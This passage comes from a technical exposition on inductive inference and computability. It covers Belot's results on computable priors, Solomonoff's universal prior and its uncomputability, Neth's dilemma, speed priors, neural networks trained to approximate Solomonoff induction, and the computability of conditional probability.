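More generally, Belot shows that a computable prior can become confident about every sequence in a collection only if a single algorithm can generate a list that includes them all. If there is such a list, a weighted mixture of the sequences on it is a computable prior that becomes confident about each of them.

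A computable prior can still give the right symbol the higher probability if that probability doesn't have to be close to 1. Belot shows how to turn any prediction algorithm into a computable prior, including one that sometimes gives no answer. The forecast starts at 1/2. If the algorithm answers after k steps, the forecast moves towards that answer by 1/10^(k+1), and if it never answers, the forecast stays at 1/2. We can calculate this forecast to any precision without knowing whether the algorithm will ever answer, because a late answer hardly changes it.

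Applied to the algorithm for self-describing sequences, this gives a computable prior that favours the right symbol every time except at the first 1. But its forecasts stay between 0.49 and 0.51, so it loses at least 0.97 bits per symbol, almost as much as the uniform prior. A different prior could do better on some sequences, but not on all. Belot proves that for any margin around 1/2, however small, if a computable prior learns every self-describing sequence, its forecasts must fall within that margin infinitely often on at least one of them.

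The same technique gives a computable prior that favours the right symbol almost all the time on every computable sequence. It relies on an algorithm that Karlis Podnieks described in 1975. After n symbols, this algorithm runs the first log₂ n programs in parallel until it finds one that has output all the observed symbols and one more, which it uses as its prediction. A program that makes a wrong prediction is never used again, so the algorithm makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million symbols. It may give no answer for a long time before the right program is among those it runs, but the proportion of symbols it fails to predict correctly still falls towards zero. This is compatible with Putnam's argument, which requires only that the failures never stop on some computable sequences.

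Bayesian updating therefore doesn't reduce the set of sequences on which a computable reasoner can eventually favour the right symbol every time. The loss of confidence comes from combining Bayesian updating with computability. An uncomputable prior could become confident about every computable sequence, and a computable predictor that isn't Bayesian could name the next symbol without having to assign it a probability.

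Belot's results also count against Putnam's preference for working through a list of hypotheses. A learner who uses a fixed list of computable sequences supplied by an algorithm, and always predicts with the first one that fits the data so far, can't learn all the self-describing sequences, but a computable Bayesian can. Every such learner also does no better than chance in the long run on some computable sequence.

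Belot proves that no computable prior can both learn every self-describing sequence and give the computable sequences a total probability of 1. A Bayesian who knows that their observations come from a computable sequence should assign that total probability of 1. But to learn every self-describing sequence with a computable prior, they must give some probability to the sequence being uncomputable.

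## A prior that mixes every computable hypothesis

An agent with an uncomputable prior can learn every computable pattern. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed several priors that make this possible. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* describes the idea as a single prior that can be used in place of each actual prior.

The simplest of Solomonoff's proposals uses a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, ... of all the computable priors for binary sequences, numbered by their programs. Each prior on the list serves as a hypothesis about what generates the symbols. Some are deterministic and give a single infinite sequence probability 1, while others describe random processes, such as tosses of a coin with a 70% chance of a 1. Give hypothesis μᵢ a positive weight w(i), such as 2^-i, so that the weights sum to 1. The mixture ξ then gives each finite sequence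 x the probability

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + ...

The mixture is coherent because every hypothesis in it is coherent. Its forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts, and conditionalization shifts the weights towards the hypotheses that predicted well. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one gives a 90% chance that the next symbol is a 1 while the other gives 50%. The mixture's forecast is 70%. If a 1 appears, the weights become 64% and 36%.

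### Dominance and the cost of a small weight

No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x)

This inequality is called dominance. It means that the mixture gives every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that hypothesis i gives it. Taking logarithms gives the bound on a mixture's log loss:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i)

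If hypothesis i has weight 2^-20, or about one in a million, the mixture's total log loss on x is at most 20 bits more than the hypothesis's, however long x is.

If that hypothesis is deterministic and true, it loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits over the whole infinite sequence. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can do this at most 20 times.

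If the symbols come from a random process with the probabilities μᵢ, the convergence theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that the mixture's forecasts converge to those of μᵢ with probability 1. The exceptions, such as an endless run of 1s from a fair coin, together have probability 0. Hutter also gives Solomonoff's 1978 bound on the speed of convergence. The expected sum, over all steps, of the squared difference between the two forecasts is at most half the natural logarithm of 1/w(i), which is about 6.9 for a weight of 2^-20. Each forecast that differs from that of μᵢ by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 700, though the bound doesn't limit when they occur.

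The convergence theorem assumes that a computable process generates the symbols, but the loss bound holds for every sequence. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that nature need not be subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. Even if the process is not computable, the mixture includes every method that statisticians could program, so its total loss exceeds that of any such method by at most a constant.

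Sterkenburg points out that, despite this guarantee, the mixture's forecasts can fail to converge to the correct symbols even when some computable predictor's forecasts do. A predictor can approach certainty so slowly that its total loss grows without limit, and the bound then allows the mixture to make bad forecasts forever, at longer and longer intervals.

### Why the mixture is uncomputable

The mixture is not computable, as Solomonoff noted in 1964, even though its hypotheses and the weights 2^-i all are. This is because no algorithm can list the computable priors. If one could, we could calculate ξ(x) to any precision by adding enough terms, since the terms after the kth sum to at most 2^-k. The mixture would then be a computable prior that learns every computable sequence, which the diagonal argument rules out.

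As with Putnam's lists of hypotheses, an algorithm can list all programs but can't remove exactly the defective ones. A program is defective here if it doesn't return a probability for every finite sequence, or if its probabilities don't add up correctly.

Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made Solomonoff's approach rigorous in 1970 and 1971. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, credits Levin with fixing a flaw in the original definition. Levin's framework avoids the listing problem by including the defective programs too.

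Ordinary computable functions show why this might help. Suppose an algorithm could list exactly the programs that return a number for every input. We could then write a program that, given input i, runs the ith program on the list on i and adds 1 to the result. The new program would return a number for every input, so it should be on the list, but it would differ from every program there. The contradiction disappears if we list all programs, including those that sometimes run forever. Given its own number, the new program must finish running itself before it can add 1, so it never returns anything.

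### Programs that stop producing output

Levin's hypotheses are machines that read a stream of coin flips and write 0s and 1s that they can't erase. Let ν(x) be the probability that a machine's output begins with x. If the machine is certain to keep writing forever, ν is a computable prior, and every computable prior comes from some machine of this kind.

Other machines may stop writing. Suppose a machine reads one coin flip. If it is heads, the machine writes 0s forever. If it is tails, the machine writes a single 1, runs program n, and writes more 1s only if program n halts. The probability that the output begins with a 1 is 1/2. But if program n never halts, nothing follows that 1, so ν(10) and ν(11) are both zero, and the probabilities of all sequences of length two add up to only 1/2.

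A function like this is a semi-measure. It gives the empty sequence a probability of at most 1, and the two continuations of a sequence may have a total probability below that of the sequence itself:

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

The semi-measures that these machines produce are exactly the semi-computable ones. An algorithm can list all the machines because every valid table of instructions counts, whether or not the machine keeps writing. A universal machine can therefore imitate them all. If we feed it random coin flips, the probability that its output begins with x is the universal prior, M(x):

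M(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| over every program p that makes the machine write x

Here p is the string of flips the machine has read when it writes the last symbol of x, and |p| is its length. The chance that random flips produce p is 2^-|p|, so shorter programs contribute more. The universal prior is also a mixture, because the first flips in effect determine which other machine the universal machine simulates. Sterkenburg reports a theorem that the priors defined by universal machines are the same as the mixtures of all semi-computable semi-measures, provided the weights are computable.

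An algorithm can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^-|p| whenever a program p has written x. M is therefore a semi-computable semi-measure, and it dominates every semi-computable semi-measure. By contrast, no computable prior dominates every computable prior.

The mixture's guarantees also hold for the universal prior M. If a program of 1,000 bits prints the binary digits of π, then M gives any beginning of that sequence a probability of at least 2^-1000, so M's total loss over all the digits is at most 1,000 bits.

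Supporters often present the greater weight on shorter programs as a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg is sceptical, because the proof that the universal prior predicts well uses only dominance, which any positive weights guarantee. Feeding the machines a different random source can also define the same family of priors, but a program's contribution then no longer depends simply on its length.

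The missing probability is harder to interpret. Some writers treat it as the probability that the observations will end, perhaps because the universe ends. Sterkenburg objects that if binary sequences can encode any learning problem, they could also encode the observations ending. He sees semi-measures mainly as a formal device for obtaining a class that contains its own universal member.

Solomonoff removed the gap by normalization, dividing the forecasts for 0 and 1 by their sum so that they add up to 1 and keep the same ratio. The normalized prior is coherent and still dominates every semi-computable semi-measure, but it is no longer semi-computable, because a coherent semi-computable prior would be fully computable.

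### Why forecasts are harder to calculate

A predictor needs the forecast M(x1) / M(x), which is less computable than M. It is a ratio of two semi-computable numbers, so it is limit-computable, but its estimates can move both up and down. Suppose that after an hour the estimates are 0.009 for M(x1) and 0.010 for M(x), which makes the forecast 90%. If the algorithm then finds programs that write x0, and these raise the estimate of M(x) by 0.010, the forecast falls to 45%. Finding more programs that write x1 could later raise it again.

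Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, first proved that the universal prior's forecasts are not semi-computable. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof using his version of Putnam's construction, a sequence in which each run of 0s ends with a 1 once the forecast for another 0 is above 1/2. If an algorithm could approximate every forecast from below, it could build such a sequence by checking longer and longer runs of 0s in parallel until a lower bound above 1/2 showed that the forecast was above 1/2 too. The universal prior would then give infinitely many symbols of a computable sequence, the 1s, a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the loss bound.

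Removing every program that eventually stops writing would avoid the missing probability, but we would have to know which programs write forever. Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers any question about whether a program halts, cannot always tell us this. It can settle whether a program writes a first symbol, a second, a third and so on, but only one symbol at a time, so checking an endless sequence would never finish.

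Leike and Hutter determined the grade of each version:

| Version of the universal prior | Probability of a sequence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Semi-computable | Limit-computable |
| Normalized | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Without programs that stop writing | Approximable from above with a halting oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| Without those programs, normalized | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |

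These grades are the best possible in general, although for the two versions that exclude programs, the proofs cover only particular universal machines. On those machines, neither version is limit-computable, so no ordinary algorithm can produce guesses that converge to its probabilities. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal method must be at least limit-computable, because otherwise nobody could approximate it.

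Choosing actions can be harder than forecasting. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with an analogue of the universal prior, is not limit-computable. However, limit-computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's expected reward.

### The same conflict at higher grades

Hutter proves that no limit-computable predictor dominates all the others. So even if we accept every limit-computable predictor as legitimate, because the universal prior's forecasts are only limit-computable, we won't find a dominant one among them. His proof uses the fact that a number is limit-computable exactly when an algorithm with a halting oracle can compute it. Given a series of guesses that converges, the algorithm can use the oracle to check whether any later guess will differ from the current one by more than a chosen margin,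 and move through the guesses until none will. Conversely, an ordinary algorithm can imitate the oracle by guessing its answers and correcting them, as it can for the halting prior.

The diagonal argument therefore applies again, and any predictor computable with the oracle fails on some sequence that is also computable with the oracle. The universal prior is one such predictor. We can use the oracle to calculate its forecasts and, at each step, write a symbol to which it assigns a probability of about 1/2 or less. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, and the universal prior loses about a bit or more on it at every step.

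Levin's repair also works for algorithms with the oracle. Among the semi-measures that such algorithms can approximate from below, one dominates all the others. But Sterkenburg's proof works for these algorithms too, so none of them can approximate that semi-measure's forecasts from below. The same two arguments apply to a stronger oracle that answers halting questions about machines using the first one, and to every stronger oracle built in the same way.

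A limit-computable prior can dominate a larger class than the semi-computable semi-measures. Hutter notes that Jürgen Schmidhuber found such a class, which contains its own universal member, and that no largest class exists.

### Is uncomputability an acceptable price?

In his 2009 chapter *Algorithmic Probability*, Solomonoff treated uncomputability as a consequence of completeness. A method is complete if it eventually finds any regularity in the data that an algorithm could describe. He considered the uncomputability benign and wrote that it "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". In 1997 he had called the universal prior a kind of "gold standard" for systems that learn from data, as quoted in Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022).

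The diagonal argument supports Solomonoff's claim that a complete prediction method must be incomputable, because every computable method fails to learn some computable sequence. It is less clear that a forecaster can achieve completeness by giving up computability. Anyone who uses the universal prior must at some point stop improving the estimate and announce a forecast. Sterkenburg argues that if an algorithm decides when to stop, the announced forecasts are computable, so the method is no longer complete. If the decision is uncomputable, then being able to approximate the prior by algorithm does not make complete prediction achievable.

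Supporters and critics draw different conclusions from the same theorems. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) say in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference. Sterkenburg (2026) concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He holds that a method must meet both of Putnam's conditions, learning every computable pattern and being computable. A defender might call the universal prior the best compromise between them, but Sterkenburg replies that it could equally be said to satisfy neither properly. It isn't computable, and the class it dominates includes semi-measures that don't correspond to any ordinary method of prediction.

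A defender could give up the second condition and value the universal prior only for what an agent can learn with it. Sterkenburg then asks why we should prefer it to the simple mixture of computable priors, which is coherent without normalization and rests on the more natural assumption that a computable process generates the data.

A mixture of computable priors can have limit-computable forecasts, as the universal prior does, if we repair defective programs instead of removing them. Ease of approximation in this sense is therefore not a reason to prefer the universal prior. To make the repairs, we use a halting oracle to check each program that is supposed to return exact fractions as probabilities, first on all sequences of length 1, then length 2, and so on. If a program fails at some length, we keep its probabilities for shorter sequences and treat every later symbol as a fair coin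 toss. The resulting prior is computable in every case, because a program that fails leaves only a finite table of probabilities followed by coin tosses.

With the oracle, an algorithm can therefore list these repaired priors and compute their mixture, so the mixture and its forecasts are limit-computable. Requiring exact fractions loses nothing important, since every computable prior is dominated by one that uses only fractions. The universal prior still has the advantage that an algorithm can approximate its probabilities for whole sequences from below, but this advantage does not extend to its forecasts.

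## What is lost when the universal prior is approximated

Anyone who wants to forecast with the universal prior must replace it with something an algorithm can calculate. The usual substitute for the prior probability of a sequence x is calculated by running every program of at most L bits for at most s steps, then adding 2^-|p| for each program p that has written x by then. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way, but also caps the length of the output. The calculation always finishes, because it covers finitely many programs and steps. As the caps rise, the total for x never falls, and it converges to M(x), the probability that the universal prior assigns to x.

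The user can't tell how much of M(x) is still missing. Suppose the programs found so far contribute 2^-30, and one 10-bit program is still running. If that program writes x, it will add 2^-10 and make the total about a million times larger; otherwise it will add nothing. A general method for telling when the missing part had become small would make M computable, which it isn't. Forecasts are harder still, since more computation can move them further from their final values.

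The approximation still predicts well when a short program outputs the observed sequence within the caps, because the program's length bounds the log loss, as it does for the universal prior. But the user has to keep raising the caps to predict indefinitely, and if an algorithm decides when to raise them, Putnam's argument applies to the resulting predictor.

### Neth's dilemma

The universal prior also depends on a choice of universal machine. In most programming languages, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. But we could design a universal machine that has a single short instruction for the second pattern and needs a long program for the first. After ten 0s, a prior based on an ordinary language would favour another 0, while one based on this machine could favour a 1. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* compares this to the philosopher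 Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and which hypothesis is simpler depends on which words are basic in the language.

The standard defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate, because the forecasts of all universal priors converge with probability 1 to the same values when the data come from a computable process. This doesn't help someone with only ten observations. Sterkenburg adds that any two universal priors have some sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

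Neth argues that the defence fails for computable approximations. He assumes that an acceptable approximation must be coherent, to avoid sure losses, and computable, so that someone can use it. By the diagonal argument, each such approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, but another approximation may give it a positive probability. The two may then disagree forever. For example, Laplace's rule and the prior that gives half its weight to the alternating sequence are both computable. After a million alternating symbols, the first still gives the next symbol in the alternation a probability of about 1/2, while the second gives it a probability close to 1.

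Neth also uses a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two polarizing, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event approaches 1 as both learn the same data. The two priors could be approximations based on different universal machines, or on the same machine with different rules for raising the caps.

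If supporters of the universal prior use computable approximations, they can therefore no longer promise that the choice of machine will stop mattering. To guarantee that convergence, they need a prior that nobody can calculate.

One could try to escape the dilemma by accepting only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Neth replies that these approximations would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid. One could also claim to hold the universal prior itself and use the approximation only to calculate and report it. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that a physical reasoner can hold an uncomputable prior.

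A better reply is that Neth shows only that convergence isn't guaranteed. The probability of polarization must be positive, but it could be tiny. There may also be a large class of patterns that two approximations both learn, and they will eventually agree on those. Accepting this reply means giving up the claim to universality, but the approximations may still agree enough for practical forecasting.

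### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior in 2002 that penalizes programs for running time as well as length. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse it along with a variant of their own:

S(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| / t(p, x) over every program p that writes x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to write x. Doubling the running time reduces a program's contribution as much as adding one bit to its length, so a program contributes about as much as one that is 10 bits longer and 1,000 times faster. Schmidhuber's prior is the same up to a constant factor, except that it weights length twice as heavily, with 2^-2|p| in place of 2^-|p|.

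The time penalty puts a known bound on the error. Programs that need more than T steps to write x together contribute at most 1/T, so running every program for T steps gives a total within 1/T of the true value. Only finitely many programs can finish within T steps, because reading each bit of a program takes at least one step. Both priors leave some probability unassigned, as the universal prior does, but normalizing either of these gives a coherent prior that is still computable.

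Filan and colleagues prove that both priors learn every sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning that generating n symbols takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps. If a forecaster always picks the symbol that the prior makes more likely, the number of errors in the first n symbols is at most proportional to log n. Going from a thousand symbols to a million therefore roughly doubles the bound. The universal prior's guarantee is stronger because it limits the total number of errors on an infinite sequence.

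For random processes whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, their variant's expected loss over n symbols exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the process by an amount that grows no faster than √(n log n), so the extra loss per symbol falls towards zero. Whether Schmidhuber's prior does as well is an open question. A program that writes random data usually has to be about as long as the data's information content, so counting length twice adds a penalty that can grow with every symbol.

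These priors are also expensive to compute:

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Variant by Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed in the worst case | At most exponential | At most doubly exponential |
| Time needed on a polynomial-time sequence | Polynomial | At most exponential |
| Learns polynomial-time sequences | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts polynomial-time random processes | Unknown | Yes |

For a sequence of 100 symbols, the worst-case bound for Schmidhuber's prior exceeds 2^200 steps, or about 10^60. No algorithm can approximate either speed prior to within a small percentage in polynomial time on all sequences. If one could, the diagonal construction would produce a polynomial-time sequence on which that algorithm predicted every symbol incorrectly. Filan and colleagues note that the speed priors resemble the universal prior in this way, since each succeeds on a class of sequences and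 therefore cannot belong to that class.

Speed priors also support the better reply to Neth. Suppose two people base speed priors on different universal machines, each of which can simulate the other with only a polynomial slowdown. The same sequences are then polynomial-time on both machines, and on any such sequence each person makes at most a constant times log n errors in the first n symbols. They can therefore disagree about which symbol is more likely only about that often. This agreement depends on a substantive assumption about the world, that the patterns worth learning are quick to compute, but some alternatives require a stronger one. For example, a predictor Vladimir Vovk described in 1989 runs in polynomial time, but its user must choose the polynomial in advance and may fail to predict any process that needs more time.

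### Networks trained on random programs

Another approach is to do most of the computation in advance. If we train a neural network to minimize log loss on sequences drawn from a mixture of sources, the best forecasts it can learn are those of the mixture. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore generated random programs for a simple universal machine with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of its output. They trained five types of network on this data, in three sizes, for 500,000 steps, with 128 sequences per step.

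Larger networks predicted better, and all the networks beat a loose benchmark based on the length of the program behind each sequence. Nobody can calculate the universal prior's own forecasts for comparison, so the researchers also trained networks on random sources in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An algorithm can calculate the best Bayesian forecasts for these sources. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer, the type of network used in large language models, matched those forecasts. So did the largest LSTM, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory.

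When the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long, four times the training length, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. Young and Witbrock's *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the cause may be how the Transformers encoded each symbol's position, since their training included no codes for positions beyond 256. The failure matters because the universal prior's main guarantees concern what happens as a sequence gets longer. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that their networks are universal in the same sense as the prior.

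Good average performance doesn't rule out serious failures either. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose expected log loss, on sequences drawn from a universal mixture, is only slightly higher than the mixture's own. Suppose a predictor copies the mixture's forecasts except after one particular beginning, which has probability 2^-20, or about one in a million. After that beginning, it treats the next 10,000 symbols of one particular continuation as fair coin tosses. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss, about one time in a million, so the expected loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. But on that continuation, the predictor does no better than chance for 10,000 symbols, even if a short program generates all of them.

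If the predictor's average excess loss is η bits, its extra squared error, averaged over all sources weighted by prior probability, is at most about 0.7η. For a single source of weight w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w. Li and Teng prove that errors of this size are possible for infinitely many computable sources. Their paper is a preprint, and they report using AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked. The argument about rare beginnings is short enough to verify by hand.

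These results apply to a computable predictor only up to some fixed sequence length. If the predictor's average excess loss stayed finite over infinite sequences, the bound would also make its total loss finite on every computable sequence, which the diagonal argument rules out.

Li and Teng's average guarantee still holds if we train a predictor with one universal machine and judge it with another, but the term for approximation error can grow by a factor of 4^c, where c is the largest difference in bits between the complexities that the two machines assign to any source. If c is 10 bits, the factor is about a million. This result partly answers Neth because it limits the average effect of changing machines, but the limit is useful only if the machines are very similar or the approximation is extremely accurate.

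### Simplicity bias in ordinary networks

Other researchers ask whether ordinary neural networks already favour simple patterns in a similar way. Sterkenburg discusses *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues. They studied networks that learn Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer for each combination of yes-or-no inputs. Choosing a network's parameters at random also chooses a function at random, so the network's design defines a prior over functions before any training.

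Mingard and colleagues found that this prior strongly favours simple functions. A function's probability roughly follows 2^-K, where K is an estimate of its complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a standard method for shortening files. For example, there are 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs, so an even spread would give each a probability of 2^-128. Under the 2^-K pattern, a function with an estimated complexity of 20 bits would have a probability of around 2^-20. They suggest that this bias helps explain why networks generalize well when real data are also simple, and note a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's method.

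Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but doubts that the comparison with Solomonoff adds to the explanation. Lempel-Ziv compression detects some kinds of regularity and misses others. The digits of π, for example, have a short program but look almost random to a compressor that searches for repeated strings. A match with Lempel-Ziv complexity is therefore evidence of one bias. An explanation of the networks' success would still have to show that this bias suits the data they learn from.

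### Is the universal prior a useful "gold standard"?

Sterkenburg objects more generally to treating the universal prior as a standard for practical methods. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine that simulates that predictor first and reaches all other programs only beyond the chosen caps. The predictor then counts as an approximation of the universal prior for that machine, even if it is the uniform prior, whose predictions never change with the data. Describing progress in machine learning as ever closer approximation of the universal prior is therefore not very informative, because any sequence of computable methods would fit that description.

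A defender can answer by choosing the machine before looking at the predictor. The uniform prior is then a poor approximation for most ordinary machines, and a measure like Li and Teng's η quantifies how poor. But this requires a reason to prefer one machine, and the universal prior's guarantees don't provide one because they hold for every universal machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proposes spreading belief over many universal machines and learning from data which ones predict well. Someone still has to choose the machines' initial weights, and by the paper's own account the method is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's.

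Sterkenburg also argues that the advice to approximate the universal prior is too weak to guide anyone, because the theory gives no way to tell which approximations will do better in the short term. In his view, it is little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He recommends instead that researchers accept that every computable method favours some patterns over others, and think carefully about which patterns their own method should favour.

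The speed prior suggests that the theory offers somewhat more than this. Filan and colleagues started from the universal prior's definition, added a penalty for computation time, and proved which patterns the resulting prior learns and how quickly. Their proof used a form of dominance weakened by a factor that depends on running time. Still, the case for using a speed prior depends on its own guarantees and on whether the data come from processes that are quick to compute.

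The universal prior may also be useful as a measure of what a reasoner with unlimited computation could learn from the available data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends a theory of this kind, in which every program is a possible predictor, and suggests that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the Transformer. Nobody has to calculate the prior's forecasts to use it this way. For example, if a practical method loses a million bits on a sequence generated by a known 1,000-bit program, it is missing a pattern that could be learned from the data, since the universal prior would lose at most about 1,000 bits. But the comparison generally can't show that a method has missed nothing, because when no short program is known, nobody can in general rule out that one exists.

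## How a computable prior can have an uncomputable posterior

A reasoner with a computable prior doesn't have to replace it with an approximation, but may still be unable to compute the posterior. The posterior is computable if the evidence is a finite sequence of symbols, but may not be if the evidence is an exact real number, such as a length known to infinitely many decimal places.

### Evidence with positive probability

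If evidence E has positive probability and an algorithm can calculate both P(A and E) and P(E) to any desired precision, it can also calculate their ratio, which is the posterior probability of a claim A. It first calculates P(E) with increasing precision until it finds a positive lower bound, which determines how precisely it must calculate both numbers. If P(E) is at least 2^-20, for example, calculating both to within 2^-30 gives the ratio to within about 0.002. Less probable evidence requires more precision, but the amount required is always finite.

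Even when the evidence E has positive probability, a computable prior can have an uncomputable posterior if P(E) is uncomputable. Suppose someone picks a program at random, with probability 2^-n for program n, and the evidence is that this program halts. The probability of this evidence, h, is the sum of 2^-n over all programs that halt, which is semi-computable but not computable. The posterior probability of program n is 2^-n / h if it halts and zero if it doesn't, so an algorithm that computed these posteriors would solve the halting problem.

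Ackerman, Freer and Roy therefore require the evidence E to be "almost decidable", which means that an algorithm can determine whether E is true, except in cases with a total probability of zero. The evidence that a randomly drawn program halts does not meet this requirement.

*A domain-theoretic framework for conditional probability and Bayesian updating in programming* (2025) builds a similar requirement into its description of evidence, which pairs the outcomes already known to fit the evidence with those known not to fit. Suppose the first group has probability 0.3 and the second 0.5. Because the second group is ruled out, P(E) is at most 0.5. If A is true in outcomes from the first group with a total probability of 0.2, its posterior is at least 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. Such lower bounds never fall as the two groups grow, and the paper shows that conditional probability is computable in this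 framework.

### Evidence with probability zero

Suppose X is a real number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are set by independent tosses of a fair coin. Each possible string of its first k digits has probability 2^-k, so every exact value of X has probability zero. Conditioning on an exact value would mean dividing zero by zero.

We could instead condition on X lying in a small interval around the observed value, then take the limit of the posterior as the interval shrinks. But the result can depend on how we shrink it, a problem known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose U and V are independent random numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we learn that they are equal. If we treat "equal" as the limit where their difference goes to 0, the probability that U is above 1/2 is 1/2. If we treat it as the limit where their ratio goes to 1, the probability is 3/4, because the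 same ratio allows a larger gap between larger numbers and so gives them more weight. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, notes that there is no canonical way to condition on an event like this in isolation.

Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 solution was to condition on a variable, such as the difference or the ratio, instead of a single event. A rule then gives a posterior for each value the variable could take. For any range of values, the average posterior for A, multiplied by the probability of the range, must equal the prior probability that A is true and the value lies in the range. This requirement determines the rule except on a set of values with total probability zero. Since every exact value of X has probability zero, this requirement still allows any posterior for the one value we observe.

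Requiring the rule to be continuous removes this freedom. A rule is continuous if values close enough together give posteriors as close as we like. Ackerman, Freer and Roy show that two continuous rules must agree at every value whose surrounding intervals all have positive probability. So if a continuous rule exists, there is one natural answer to calculate.

A posterior without a continuous rule is uncomputable because an algorithm has to answer after reading finitely many digits of the data. In one of their examples, a fair coin decides how to choose a number X between 0 and 1. If it lands heads, X is a randomly chosen fraction, and every fraction in that range has positive probability. If it lands tails, X is drawn uniformly from the whole range, so it is almost certainly not a fraction. Someone who knew all of X could tell which way the coin landed. But an algorithm can't tell from the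 digits it has read, because every finite string of digits is the beginning of both fractions and other numbers.

By their account, Roy found the same kind of discontinuity, in an analysis published in 2011, in the learning problem that Osherson, Stob and Weinstein used to show a disadvantage of computable Bayesianism. The discontinuity appears when the learner conditions on the whole infinite sequence of data.

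### A toy construction

A posterior can also be uncomputable when a continuous rule exists. Suppose we choose program n with probability 2^-n and toss a fair coin to set a bit C to 0 or 1. We then write a real number X in binary, using a new coin toss for each digit, except that if program n halts at step h, digit h of X is a copy of C.

We can generate the first k digits of X by running program n for k steps. If it halts at step h within that time, we copy C into digit h. Otherwise, all k digits are ordinary coin tosses, and we don't need to know whether the program will halt later.

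The same procedure gives exact probabilities. If program n hasn't halted within k steps, the probability of a given n, value of C and string of k digits is 2^-n × 1/2 × 2^-k. If it has halted, the probability is twice this when digit h matches C and zero otherwise. The joint prior over n, C and X is therefore computable.

Suppose a reasoner learns n and every digit of X, and wants the probability that C is 1. If program n halts at step h, digit h reveals C, so the posterior is 0 or 1. If the program never halts, X carries no information about C, and the posterior is 1/2. An algorithm that calculated this posterior to within 0.1 would therefore solve the halting problem.

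Such an algorithm would let us decide whether program n halts. It must give its estimate after reading finitely many digits of X, so we can try every finite string of digits in parallel until it gives one. An estimate near 1/2 means that the program never halts, and an estimate near 0 or 1 means that it does. This works even if the algorithm is wrong for some values of X with total probability zero. Its estimate applies to every X that begins with the string, and those values have positive probability, so the estimate must be right for nearly all of them.

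The posterior after any finite number of digits is still computable. It stays at 1/2 until the reasoner has read digit h, then moves to 0 or 1 and never changes again. The posterior given all of X is therefore limit-computable, like the forecasts of the halting prior.

### The theorem

The central theorem in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* says that there are two random quantities W and Y, both between 0 and 1, that meet three conditions:

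1. With probability 1, an algorithm supplied with coin tosses can generate W and Y together to any requested precision.
2. Some rule for the posterior of Y given W is continuous on a set of values of W with probability 1.
3. No algorithm calculates the posterior on any set of values of W with probability 1.

The toy construction meets all three conditions. Let Y be C, and combine n and X into a single number W by writing n−1 zeros, then a 1, then the digits of X. The procedure for generating X satisfies the first condition. The second holds because the posterior for a given n depends on at most one digit of X, so two values of W that share enough digits have the same posterior. Numbers with two binary expansions, such as 1/2 (0.1000... and 0.0111...), have total probability zero. The third condition follows from the argument about finite strings.

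However, as with the halting prior, a finite table is enough in most cases. A table of when each of the first 20 programs halts, if ever, gives the right posterior unless n is above 20, which has a probability of about one in a million.

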